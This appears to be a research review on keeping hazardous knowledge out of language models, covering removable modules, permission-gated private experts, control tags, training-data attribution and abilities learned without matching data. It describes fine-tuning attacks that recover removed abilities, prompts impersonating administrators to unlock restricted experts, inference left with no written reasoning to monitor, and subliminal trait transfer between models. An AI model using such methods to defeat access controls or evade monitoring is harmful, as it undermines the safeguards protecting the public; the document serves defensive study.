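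Removing a module mainly made the model worse at predicting technical words. In a sentence about nuclear fission, for example, it became worse at predicting "fission" and "scission", but not the ordinary words around them. Roland and colleagues could also turn a module partly on by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. Performance on the module's subject rose smoothly with that number, and general performance didn't change. An operator could in principle set a virology module lower for a university class than for a vaccine laboratory.

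LoRA did about as well as GRAM in this test, which matters to developers because LoRA is much more familiar and doesn't require changing how the main model trains. But switching on all four LoRA adapters at once made performance worse in every area, whereas GRAM's virology score stayed the same with all four modules on. Anthropic counts sixteen possible configurations from one GRAM run. Roland and colleagues report results for six: no modules, each module alone, and all four together.

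The simulated attacker in this experiment had limited resources. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 512 passages per removed subject, about half a million tokens, and went through them up to 200 times. O'Brien's team had attacked its filtered models with about 600 times as much text. GRAM and filtering both resisted the smaller attack well, while fine-tuning undid most of the unlearning. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with more resources could probably recover part of the removed ability, even from a filtered model.

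### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes. The general training text grew from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens, and the tagged text was always 1% of that amount. At every size, GRAM's results were close to those of a filtered model that kept virology but lacked the other three subjects. For both, the ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew.

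They suggest that a small model improves on nuclear physics papers mostly by getting better at English, which it can learn from any text. A larger model has already learned English, so more of its improvement comes from learning physics. If this speculation is right, tests on small models understate the effect of removal.

Anthropic's article says that getting around the protection took relatively more effort and resources as models grew. But the attack used 512 passages per subject at every model size, while the largest model had trained on about a hundred times as much text as the smallest. Roland and colleagues say they expected a fixed attack to become less effective under these conditions. It's therefore unclear how much of the trend would remain if the attacker's data grew too.

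The results at the two largest sizes, 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, are also the least certain, because Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at each size. At 5 billion, GRAM did suspiciously well on virology with the module on. They attribute this to having fixed the flaw in how the program combined updates while still giving the modules extra tagged text to compensate for it. Their graph shows their guess at the correct value as a dotted line. The mistake affects the score with the module on, so it doesn't directly undermine the evidence on removal.

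### When half the tags are missing

In the experiment most relevant to tagging, Roland and colleagues removed the tags from half of the training data. A classifier run over the whole web would also miss some documents, though probably not half. The models had 400 million parameters, and the modules were much smaller than before because the original sizes didn't work well in this setting.

For filtering and LoRA, untagged text counted as general text. For GRAM, the program switched on and updated the core and all the modules for every untagged batch. Roland and colleagues then removed all four modules and averaged the results over the four subjects.

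| | GRAM | Filtering | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed subjects | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| General text | 0.96 | 0.99 | about the same as filtering |

The filtered model was trained on the untagged half of the virology papers as ordinary text and learned from them normally. GRAM was trained on the same papers plus the tagged ones, but was worse at virology after its modules were removed.

The proposed explanation is called absorption. Early in training, the virology module learns from tagged papers to help predict virology text. When the model then trains on an untagged virology paper with every module on, the virology module already responds more strongly than the others. The gradient therefore falls mainly on that module, which becomes more specialised and receives a larger share of the update from the next untagged paper, so the process continues without tags.

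Shilov and colleagues found some direct evidence for this in their Spanish experiment. They gave a trained model new stories without tags and measured how much each one would change the reserved and general parameters. Spanish stories produced much larger updates to the reserved parameters than English ones did. But updates to the general parameters were similar in size for both languages, which is hard to reconcile with the low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. They took these measurements on a model trained with perfect tags, so they didn't observe absorption developing when tags were missing.

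Documents that a real classifier fails to tag may be harder to absorb than the ones whose tags these experiments removed. In the Spanish test, the untagged stories were much like the tagged ones, and the same was presumably true of GRAM's papers. A classifier tends to miss documents that look unusual, such as a Korean web page or a memoir that contains a laboratory method. If absorption depends on resemblance to tagged text, it will be weakest for those documents. Shilov's Wikipedia experiment is more realistic because it used a real classifier, and masking still removed slightly more biology than either filter.

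### Why a removed subject is only partly gone

GRAM's ratio of 0.60 is much better than filtering's 0.85, but the model still has considerable ability. Without its modules, it could predict virology papers about as well as the ordinary model could at the corresponding point in training, after reading roughly 12 million of the 20 million tokens available in each tagged subject. Some of this ability comes from general English and neighbouring science, which no method would remove, and some comes from virology that reached the core.

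Roland and colleagues compare GRAM with filtering for this reason. They claim that switching off a module gives roughly the model a developer would have got by leaving the data out of training, which isn't the same as a model with no knowledge of the subject. So any doubts about what filtered models can still do also apply to GRAM.

No model in the GRAM or masking experiments had to answer a virology question. Loss usually predicts performance on practical tasks, but the relationship may be different for a model with a missing part. Such a model might predict the prose of virology papers well but fail an exam on their content, or do badly on technical terms but still reason its way through a laboratory problem. Shilov and colleagues considered using a test of dangerous knowledge, but their models were too small to give meaningful results.

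A bigger problem is that some abilities may be impossible to separate. Much of virology is cell biology and statistics, and writing malware is mostly programming. A developer could put the shared knowledge in the core, which would leave the public with much of the hazardous ability, or in the module, which would take useful knowledge away from everyone without clearance. Anthropic calls this an open problem for filtering too.

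Roland and colleagues also don't know whether post-training would strengthen or erode the separation. If a developer trained a model to answer medical questions with the virology module on, and updated the whole network, the core might learn some of what the module contains. The developer could keep routing updates by tag, but would then need to tag every exercise and every answer the model generated.

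Like a filtered model, a restricted one can still use information in the prompt. In an online discussion of the work by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, one reply argued that removing virology knowledge would still help, because the user would have to supply large amounts of it and the company could watch for that. As with filtering, such monitoring doesn't help once people run their own copies of the model.

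Running one model for everyone also makes theft more dangerous. The company has to keep all the modules on its servers, so anyone who steals the complete weights gets the virology module too. If the company instead trained a filtered model for the public and stored the unrestricted one more securely, a thief who took the public model would get much less virology knowledge.

Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its Claude models and says it isn't sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues expect that using it in a commercial model would take significant work and add complexity that developers may not want.

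### Private experts in a finished model

Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, address per-user access by adding a restricted part to a model that somebody else has already trained. Their main test used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router chooses a few experts in each layer to process each token. They froze all the existing parameters, added 16 private experts to each of two layers, and trained only the new experts, using examples that taught the use of software tools.

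Each request to the model comes with a permission from the operator's identity system, separate from the text the user types. If the permission is missing or garbled, the request counts as unauthorised. Before the router chooses, the program sets the score of every forbidden expert to minus infinity, so the router can't select it. In the two modified layers, unauthorised requests use only the original experts and authorised requests use only the private ones.

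Huang and Singh tried 64 ways of defeating this arrangement, including prompts that imitated an administrator and batches that mixed authorised and unauthorised requests. No private expert ran in the 96 cases where the system should have refused access. They also put a comparable LoRA adapter behind a similar switch. It ran 1,225 times when it should have been off, compared with nearly 2.9 million times when it was on. Although these unwanted runs were rare, they show why an operator should check which parts of a model run instead of relying on the switch.

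The benefit to authorised users was less consistent. The private experts raised the model's score from 56% to 61% on one test of tool use and from 50.7% to 72.0% on another. On a third, which Huang and Singh kept sealed until the end, the score was effectively unchanged (15.0% to 14.4%).

Huang and Singh can show that an unauthorised request never reaches the private experts' parameters, but they don't claim that the public model lacks the ability. If Qwen had already learned virology in pretraining, adding private virology experts would leave that knowledge available to everyone. GRAM is designed to keep such knowledge out of the shared part of the model from the start, but Roland and colleagues didn't test whether a user could trick the system into switching on a module. A developer would need both protections, and could get them by training the shared part with GRAM or on filtered data,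 then using a permission system like Huang and Singh's to control access to the rest.

Neither method checks whether a user should have the permissions they were given. A compromised identity system would give the wrong person access, and an authorised user can pass the answers on to anyone. Huang and Singh also warn that tiers of access can entrench unfair or opaque restrictions, and call for a way to appeal.

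### Tags written into the text

A developer could instead put the tags in the training text itself. Every virology paper would begin with a marker naming its subject, and the model would learn to predict virology text after that marker. After training, the operator's software would add the marker to prompts from authorised users and a "general" marker to everyone else's. This takes little extra work and needs no change to the network.

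But the model still stores its knowledge of virology in the same parameters, with or without the marker. The marker only makes the model more or less likely to use what it knows. A detailed question about viral proteins might be enough of a cue to bring out the knowledge without the marker. Virology papers that were missed in tagging would make this more likely, since they would teach the model that virology can appear without a marker. And if the developer released the weights, anyone could add the marker to a prompt. Control tags therefore have much the same weakness as refusal training, which, as Anthropic notes, leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

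In a comparison close to this idea, Huang and Singh gave the original Qwen model a written statement of authorisation and changed nothing else. Its score stayed at 56% on the first test of tool use and rose from 50.7% to 54.7% on the second. The small effect is unsurprising, because written permission can't supply an ability that the model lacks. The comparison doesn't show whether control tags could withhold an ability, because Qwen hadn't been trained on such tags and Huang and Singh weren't trying to hide anything from it.

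The security tests suggest that control tags would be most vulnerable to prompts that claim special privileges. Such prompts failed against the private experts because the program did not read permissions from the prompt, but a model that uses control tags can get them only from the prompt.

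## Studies that trace a model's abilities back to its training data

Filtering experiments can show whether virology papers made a model good at virology, but they require training another model without those papers. An investigator would rather work out the answer from the finished model and its tagged training data, an approach called training data attribution.

Suppose the model correctly explains how the hepatitis B virus enters liver cells. The investigator could ask any of these questions:

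- Where does this explanation, or something like it, appear in the training data?
- Which training documents made the model more likely to give it?
- Which category of documents does the model need to answer questions like this?

A search of the training data can find a passage that matches a model's output, but the model might have produced the same output without training on that passage. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support an output, from contributive attribution, which studies how training data shaped a model's behaviour. Contributive methods mostly estimate how single documents affected a single output. Connecting a category of data to an ability, as tags are meant to do, is harder.

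### Matching text

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the published training data of the institute's OLMo models for passages that match a model's answer word for word. Looser searches often use BM25, a search-engine formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

Someone has to index the whole collection first, but each search then takes little compute and doesn't require access to the model's parameters. However, the results don't show what the model learned. A document that repeats the answer ranks highly even if the model learned the fact elsewhere, and a Korean page that taught the model the same fact may not appear. Counting the tags on the matching documents would show which categories contain documents about hepatitis B, but not which categories the model depended on.

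### How influence functions work

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if its developer retrained it without one training example. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), statisticians devised them in the 1970s and researchers adapted them to neural networks in 2017.

The reasoning starts from an ideal training run, which ends with the average loss as low as it can go. At that point the gradients of all the training examples cancel out. If the developer removes one example, the rest no longer cancel, and the parameters move until they do. How far each parameter moves depends on the curvature of the loss. Where the loss is sharply curved, the remaining examples hold a parameter almost in place, and where it is nearly flat, the parameter can move a long way. The query's gradient then converts these movements into a change in the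 loss on the query, which is the prompt and answer under investigation. The formula combines the three parts:

influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

z is the training example and q is the query. L(z) and L(q) are the model's losses on them, and ∇ is the gradient, calculated at the finished model's parameters. H is the Hessian, a square table of the average training loss's second derivatives for every pair of parameters, which describes the loss's curvature, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The ᵀ turns the query's gradient from a column into a row, so the product is a single number. Dividing it by the number of training examples gives the predicted rise in the query's loss if z is left out. A positive score means that z helped the model give the answer, although some papers use the opposite sign.

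To see why curvature matters, suppose a model has two parameters that don't interact. The query's gradient is (2, 1), the example's gradient is (1, −1), and the curvatures are 4 and 0.5.

ignoring curvature: (2 × 1) + (1 × −1) = 1

with curvature: (2 × 1 ÷ 4) + (1 × −1 ÷ 0.5) = −1.5

The example appears helpful in the first calculation and harmful in the second because the second parameter can change much more freely than the first.

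A real Hessian is far too big to calculate. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model that O'Brien and colleagues trained, it would have about 48 quintillion entries. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three shortcuts that all use compressed gradients. GradSim ignores curvature and compares the two gradients. TrackStar estimates curvature from the gradients of the training examples and queries. K-FAC approximates each layer's curvature separately, using two much smaller matrices.

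Even with these shortcuts, the investigator needs a gradient for every training example. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that influence functions took 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples. At that rate, a billion documents would take about 37 years on the same hardware. Researchers can divide the work among many machines, but they often score only a sample, which can miss influential examples. Sindlinger's team drew 5 million sentences for each test.

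The formula also depends on assumptions that usually don't hold for language models. Developers rarely train a network until its loss reaches a true minimum, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the standard mathematical fixes change what the formula estimates. Even an exact calculation might not give a definite answer, because the effect of leaving out one example can vary with random choices made during training.

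### Retraining on subsets

An investigator can avoid these assumptions by training many models on different subsets of the data and comparing them. The datamodels method fits a simple formula to the results to predict a model's output from the list of examples in its training set. Older methods leave out one example at a time or average an example's effect over many combinations. Kowal and colleagues say these older methods require too much computation to be practical, even for small models.

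The figures O'Brien and colleagues gave for their filter imply that training one of their models took roughly 15,000 chip-hours. Testing a billion documents one at a time would take a billion such runs. Testing ten categories would take only eleven, one with all the data and one without each category, although testing every combination would take 1,024. A matched filtering run is the simplest way to test the effect of leaving data out, and for a single category it is still the best causal evidence available.

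### Why scores for single documents don't add up

Suppose only two documents in a collection state a fact, and either one is enough for the model to learn it. Removing either one alone changes nothing, because the model still learns the fact from the other. Removing both prevents the model from learning it.

The opposite happens in Gupta and colleagues' toy-rocket example, where the model needs both textbooks to work out the design, so removing either one stops it from doing so. In the table, 1 means the model loses the ability and 0 means it keeps it.

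| | Remove the first document | Remove the second document | Sum of the two effects | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both documents state the fact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The model needs both textbooks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The single-document effects add up to 0 in one case and 2 in the other, but the combined effect is 1 in both. Matlin and colleagues make the general point that the summed scores of individual documents do not equal the effect of the group.

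Tags don't solve this problem, because two documents that state the same fact may belong to different categories. If one is a virology paper and the other is a hospital leaflet tagged as medicine, the model can learn the fact from either. An investigator who removed one category at a time would see no loss either time and wrongly conclude that the fact came from neither.

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, at least makes the scores add up to the total effect. It averages each document's contribution over every order in which a developer could have added the documents. In both rows of the table, each document gets a score of one half. But the number of possible combinations doubles with every extra document. Developers also need to know that removing one document works in the second row but does nothing in the first, and the equal scores hide this difference.

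Influence functions have a similar problem with repetition. They estimate the effect of giving a document slightly less weight, and that effect is small if the model has learned the same fact from forty-nine others. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) identifies another reason that useful documents get low scores. The gradient of the ordinary loss on a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. If the finished model predicts a token with a probability of 0.99, that token's gradient is a hundredth as large as under an alternative loss without this factor. A document can therefore score close to zero because the model learned its contents so well.

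### Tests with known answers

To test an attribution method, researchers need to know which training data mattered. Sindlinger and colleagues established this by retraining. They chose four grammatical patterns and a set of facts, and removed the sentences containing each one from the training data. They trained one model on the full data and another on what was left. They then kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and checked whether influence functions scored the removed sentences highest. Their models used the GPT-2 design and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

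On average, the removed sentences scored higher than the others, but the top-ranked sentences were less reliable. Up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern in "There are few cars". The figure was at most 51% for questions such as "Which girls ran?" and for words such as "anymore" that usually need a negative. It was 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts.

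Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant, since a model might learn something about "the boy hurt himself" from "the boy hurt his knee". For facts, the results were less useful to an investigator. When Sindlinger and colleagues examined a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the highest-scoring sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. Some high-scoring sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These probably scored highly because the method scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a short text.

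A search for the source of a virology fact might similarly return documents that name the virus without stating the fact. Those documents could still be tagged as virology, and an investigator who counted the tags would then overestimate how well they had traced the knowledge.

These tests also gave the methods help that an investigator may not have. The main ranking compared each sentence's influence on the correct answer with its influence on an incorrect one. For the reflexives and words like "anymore", ranking by influence on the correct answer alone was not enough.

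The facts were hard to isolate even by retraining. Wikipedia reasonably supported 3,221 of the facts, but only 261 of those were facts that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. Removing sentences about one fact sometimes improved the model's answer about another. For instance, removing "Warsaw" from the training data could make "Prague" the model's top answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

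To avoid having to isolate facts, Yu and colleagues invented them. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value. The model could have learned those values only from these documents. They then varied how many documents described each function and measured recall. For a function described by 50 documents, for example, recall was the share of those documents that ranked among the 50 highest-scoring ones.

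| | One document per fact | Fifty documents per fact |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | about 0.9 | below 0.1 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 |

TRAK estimates curvature from compressed gradients, and EK-FAC is a refinement of K-FAC. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero and also hurt EK-FAC. In another task, where the model learned invented rules for sorting objects, no gradient-based method had a recall above 0.32.

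BM25 did well on both tasks because the documents contained distinctive words, such as function names. Yu and colleagues consider this a weakness of their benchmark. BM25 also found reflexives perfectly in Sindlinger's test, where it could search for "himself", but did worse than the best influence method on facts. Text matching seems to work well when an ability is tied to obvious words in the training text, which is probably not the case for many of the abilities that worry regulators, such as planning an experiment.

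Yu and colleagues also improved the gradient methods by switching to the alternative loss and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. The evidence for a fact usually lies in a few tokens, so averaging over a whole document dilutes it. Together, the changes raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. They then tested the new scores on an existing fact-tracing benchmark by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining. At the largest removal, accuracy fell by 46% instead of 30% for EK-FAC with both changes, and by 40% instead of 8% for TRAK with the alternative loss alone.

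Existing methods may therefore have done poorly partly because of fixable mistakes. However, the best number of tokens differed between tasks, and an investigator studying a real model has no known answers to help choose that number.

### Following the training run step by step

Influence functions use only the finished model, whereas trajectory methods follow an example's effect through the later steps of training. Trajectory methods don't have to assume that training reached a minimum of the loss, but they require a detailed record of the run.

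Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared such estimates with the measured effect of leaving an example out of one training step and repeating the rest of the run. Existing methods assumed that each step depends only on the current gradient. Most developers use AdamW, which also keeps running averages of earlier gradients and adjusts the step size for each parameter. Correcting the calculation for AdamW raised the rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. For Llama 3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the smallest step size but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the largest.

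The remaining error grew with the step size and with the number of steps between the example and the end of training. These methods are therefore much better suited to short fine-tuning runs than to long training runs, where a model may train on a virology paper hundreds of thousands of steps before training ends.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *MathaMAGICal* while training small models to do arithmetic. They used MAGIC, which scores each block of training text by calculating how a small change in its weight would affect the result through every later training step. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the calculated values grew so large that 44.7% of the blocks had no usable score. Capping these values gave every block a score, but the predictions correlated only weakly with the results of retraining (0.17 and 0.22 in two runs). Over 100-step windows in a larger model,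 the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99.

### From documents to categories

Lee and colleagues' experiment is also the closest test of whether researchers can trace an ability to a category. Half of the training data was web text, and the other half was arithmetic in four labelled formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as "88 × 2 = 176", descriptions in words, and lines of computer code. The models were trained on problems that required multiplying and then adding. The researchers tested them on 200 problems that required adding first and then multiplying.

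When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed or other settings, the new ranking of individual blocks barely correlated with the old one (at most 0.09), but patterns across whole categories recurred. This is encouraging for tagging, because claims about categories may be more likely than claims about single documents to hold for more than one training run.

Worked examples and isolated facts were more than twice as common as expected among both the most helpful 5% of blocks and the most harmful 5%. Their average scores were close to zero, so someone who added up the scores by category could have concluded that neither mattered much.

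Lee and colleagues got a different result when they deleted the categories. They started from a checkpoint at which the model was just beginning to solve the problems and continued training it, leaving out one category at a time, with three runs per category. They compared the results with those from deleting the same amount of randomly chosen data.

| Data deleted | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
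|---|---|
| Random selection | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Isolated facts | 126 |
| Computer code | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | 144 |

The arithmetic ability may not have come from the worked examples. The test used the same format as those examples, so the models may have lost their familiarity with the format rather than the ability itself. Testing them in several formats would help to separate the two.

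Investigators who look at only part of a model's training can miss the source of an ability. Lee and colleagues trained one model on code and another on web text, neither of which contained arithmetic, and then trained both on the same arithmetic data in a second stage. The model that started with code solved 130 problems and the other solved 26. But deleting the arithmetic written as code from the second stage did no more damage than deleting random data. The earlier training on code had apparently prepared the model to learn arithmetic, which an analysis of the second stage alone couldn't detect.

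Several teams have checked attribution scores by changing the data that scored highest, with mixed results. Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Coalson and colleagues traced toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33% but noticeably harmed the model's general language ability. Suppressing what the model learned from small clusters of high-scoring tokens instead reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten. The document scores had lumped toxic passages together with common words and isolated odd tokens in harmless text.

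Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and, for each, used influence functions to select the 2.5% of training examples rated most helpful or most harmful. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers changed the models' behaviour substantially, and more than rewriting the answers to randomly chosen examples did. Influence scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, but this doesn't show that those examples caused the models' original behaviour.

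Kowal and colleagues had more success with removal. They fine-tuned models on datasets in which half of the examples were bad, such as harmful medical advice or insecure code, and the models began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Removing the examples that their method scored highest and retraining made such answers less common. The method traces a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a concept, such as "evil", rather than one particular answer, which is closer to tracing an ability. A rougher version took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples instead of 1,161 seconds and often worked about as well as standard influence functions. But bad examples are much easier to find in a small dataset where they make up half the total than in a web collection where they make up 0.1%.

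### When methods disagree

Attribution methods often rank documents very differently for the same model and data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared how twelve methods ranked 1,000 documents for each combination of seven models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activity, text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) or shared words.

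Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with those based on embeddings. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. The predictions were consistently more than 75% accurate only when both methods used the same kind of information. When the methods used different kinds, accuracy exceeded 65% only between those based on shared words and those based on embeddings. The pattern was much the same across models.

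Schoenegger and Roth suggest that the methods capture different kinds of influence, so each could be right about something, but an investigator still has to choose one. They warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. For instance, a developer accused of training on hazardous virology could try all twelve methods and publish only the one that attributes the model's ability to ordinary biology textbooks, and readers would have no way of knowing about the other eleven.

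Investigators could reduce this risk by choosing the method before they see any results, or by publishing results from several methods. They could also test each method on facts they planted in the training data. These steps would make disagreement between the methods harder to hide, though they wouldn't eliminate it.

### Debugging, research and regulatory findings

Attribution is already good enough for debugging, because a developer can check a lead and discard it if it's wrong. If a fine-tuned model starts giving bad medical advice, the developer can inspect the few hundred training examples with the highest attribution scores, remove those that look responsible and train again. If the ranking turns out to be useless, the developer has wasted some staff time and one short training run.

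In research, an influence score is best treated as a hypothesis about what retraining would show. Matlin and colleagues set out what different kinds of evidence can establish. An attribution estimate addresses which data contributed, under a stated definition of contribution, but doesn't establish that the same data would be useful in future training. An experiment that changes the data can show that the change worked, but not that the researchers correctly explained why. To support a claim about a category, an influence score should at least predict what happens when researchers remove the whole category, in more than one run and on tests that don't share the category's format.

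Current attribution scores are not adequate proof for a regulator who wants to show that a developer's virology collection gave its model a dangerous ability. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors could lead to "unwarranted blame", and Yu and colleagues urge caution in high-stakes uses such as copyright. The regulator would have to rely mainly on evidence from retraining the model without that category, using attribution to help decide what to remove. Nobody is likely to retrain one of the largest models to settle a dispute. Using a smaller model trained on the same data would cost less, but that model might never have had the ability.

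Outsiders also often lack access to the model or its training data. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested whether someone without full access to a model could train a substitute and trace that instead. This worked reasonably well if the substitute came from the same family of designs as the original, even if the two differed in size. It failed when the original's design was unknown, even if the outsider could query the model. Zhang and colleagues also assumed full access to the training data. A regulator with legal powers might be able to demand the data and a description of the design, but a journalist or an academic usually couldn't.

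A low score shouldn't clear a developer either, because other categories may contain the same knowledge. The developer could then truthfully report that removing its virology papers made no difference, even though those papers taught the model everything it needed.

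## Experiments in which abilities arise without data of that category

A developer that removes virology papers from its training data, or traces a model's skill back to them, assumes that skill at virology comes mainly from text about virology. The arithmetic experiment by Lee and colleagues is one reason to doubt this: a model trained first on computer code was much better at learning sums than one trained first on web text. Other researchers have tested the assumption directly by keeping something out of a model's training data and checking whether the model learns it anyway.

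### A city that no document names

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could work out a censored fact from hints scattered across its training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on statements about places with made-up names. One statement gave the distance between "City 50337" and Sydney as 16,900 km. City 50337 was Paris, but no training example included that fact.

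Knowing the unknown city's distance from Sydney places it on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city narrows it to the two points where the circles cross, and a third usually leaves one point. The model also has to know where Sydney and Paris are, which it learned in pretraining. Treutlein and colleagues made the task harder by adding noise to the distances and using only reference cities at least 2,000 km away.

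They hid five cities in this way and trained ten models on 25,225 statements each. When asked which city a number stood for, without being able to write out their reasoning, the models named the right one 56% of the time on average. They also gave the right local food an average probability of 57% when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

Putting up to 200 of the statements in the prompt, instead of training on them, essentially failed. The models therefore probably made the inference during fine-tuning, over thousands of small updates, and left no written reasoning to monitor. In another task, the models had to learn from individual flips whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 training examples, yet the fine-tuned models' probabilities favored the right answer in 22 of 24 cases.

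A content tagger would correctly label the distance statements "geography" and would have no reason to label any of them "Paris". Similarly, a developer could remove every document that states a dangerous fact but leave in ordinary laboratory protocols that together imply it. Tagging the documents by who or what produced them wouldn't help, because ordinary authors wrote them and each is harmless alone. The developer would have to test the finished model for the fact.

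Treutlein and colleagues also found the ability unreliable. Models often failed on more complex puzzles, and the training data was unusually helpful, with thousands of consistent statements about each unknown city. They judged that the models of the time were unlikely to do this with dangerous knowledge. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, so that judgement may not hold for later models.

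Later work found that models also connect different kinds of training data. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models use facts from earlier training to make inferences about later training data. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model on text saying that Pangolin, a fictional chatbot, speaks German. The model then answered in German when prompted as Pangolin. Tagging by content would presumably put that text under technology news, although it taught the model a behaviour.

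### Skills learned from the rest of the data

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) measured how much of a skill a model picks up from everything else it trains on. Most of their experiments used models that predict the next chess move. On about 7% of boards, the player to move is in check, which means their king is under attack and they must deal with the attack at once. Marosi and Antal let the models read the replies to check but didn't train them to predict those replies, much as Rathi and Radford masked medical words.

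A 64-million-parameter model trained this way had not learned the rule. When its king was in check, it put 48% of its probability on moves that ignored the check but would otherwise have been legal, compared with 2% for a normally trained model. It was still good at judging which legal replies were best. In positions with two or more legal replies, the one it rated most likely matched the move actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the normally trained model and 30% for guessing. Models trained only on games without any checks were about as good at choosing among legal replies to the first check of a new game.

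For chess, Marosi and Antal could predict the effect of withholding only some of the replies. They compared models that had made equal progress on the rest of the data:

odds with a share *f* kept = *f* × odds with everything kept + (1 − *f*) × odds with nothing kept

Suppose the odds that a model's move will be a legal escape are 9 to 1 if it was trained normally and 1 to 1 if it was trained on none of the replies. If a filter misses a tenth of the replies, the odds are 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 to 1, or about 64%. The same formula worked for country capitals in a 7-billion-parameter language model, but for most other skills it needed values fitted to the results.

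Models also needed little data to learn withheld skills. When Marosi and Antal put replies to check back into training, their chess models reached the required standard with 0.10–0.78% of the tokens that a new model needed, or 3.1–7.5% counting some preparatory steps. To test whether the models were simply fast learners, Marosi and Antal also taught them a scrambled version of the rule, which was just as hard for a new model. The scrambled rule took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as the real one, so ordinary chess had prepared the models for real replies to check in particular.

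The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as training progressed, just as other filtering studies found that it widened as models grew. But the further training had progressed, the less additional training the filtered models needed to relearn the ability. In chess and web text, this amount fell about tenfold for each unit of log odds (roughly the step from 50% to 73%) by which a normally trained model at the same stage exceeded the required standard. Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering delays a capability. They also withheld about 97% of the material on the programming language Rust from a 7-billion-parameter model, which relearned Rust in much the same way.

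This result seems to conflict with O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which resisted long fine-tuning on biothreat papers. But a rule of chess is much less to learn than a body of biological facts. The result matters most for how developers treat small datasets. If a few thousand documents can restore a skill that general training has nearly completed, a fine-tuning set deserves careful content tags even if it adds little to the total training data.

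### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Fine-tuning a model on text written by another model can pass on a preference that the text never mentions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment on subliminal learning, in which researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. The student often named the cat as its favourite animal.

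The usual explanation depends on both models starting with the same parameters. Whatever gives the teacher its preference for cats also slightly changes which numbers it produces. A student that learns to match those numbers shifts its parameters in a similar direction and so acquires the preference too. The same numbers needn't have that effect on a model that started with different parameters.

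In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found that one model can pass abilities to another, as well as preferences such as a liking for cats. They trained a teacher to count letters in a string of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to more than 95%. The teacher then answered 11,000 general instructions, and the researchers removed everything related to counting letters or spelling. A student trained on the remaining answers reached 44.1%, while one trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions stayed at 26.6%. When the researchers trained only the attention layers of both teacher and student, the student's accuracy rose to 59.8%.

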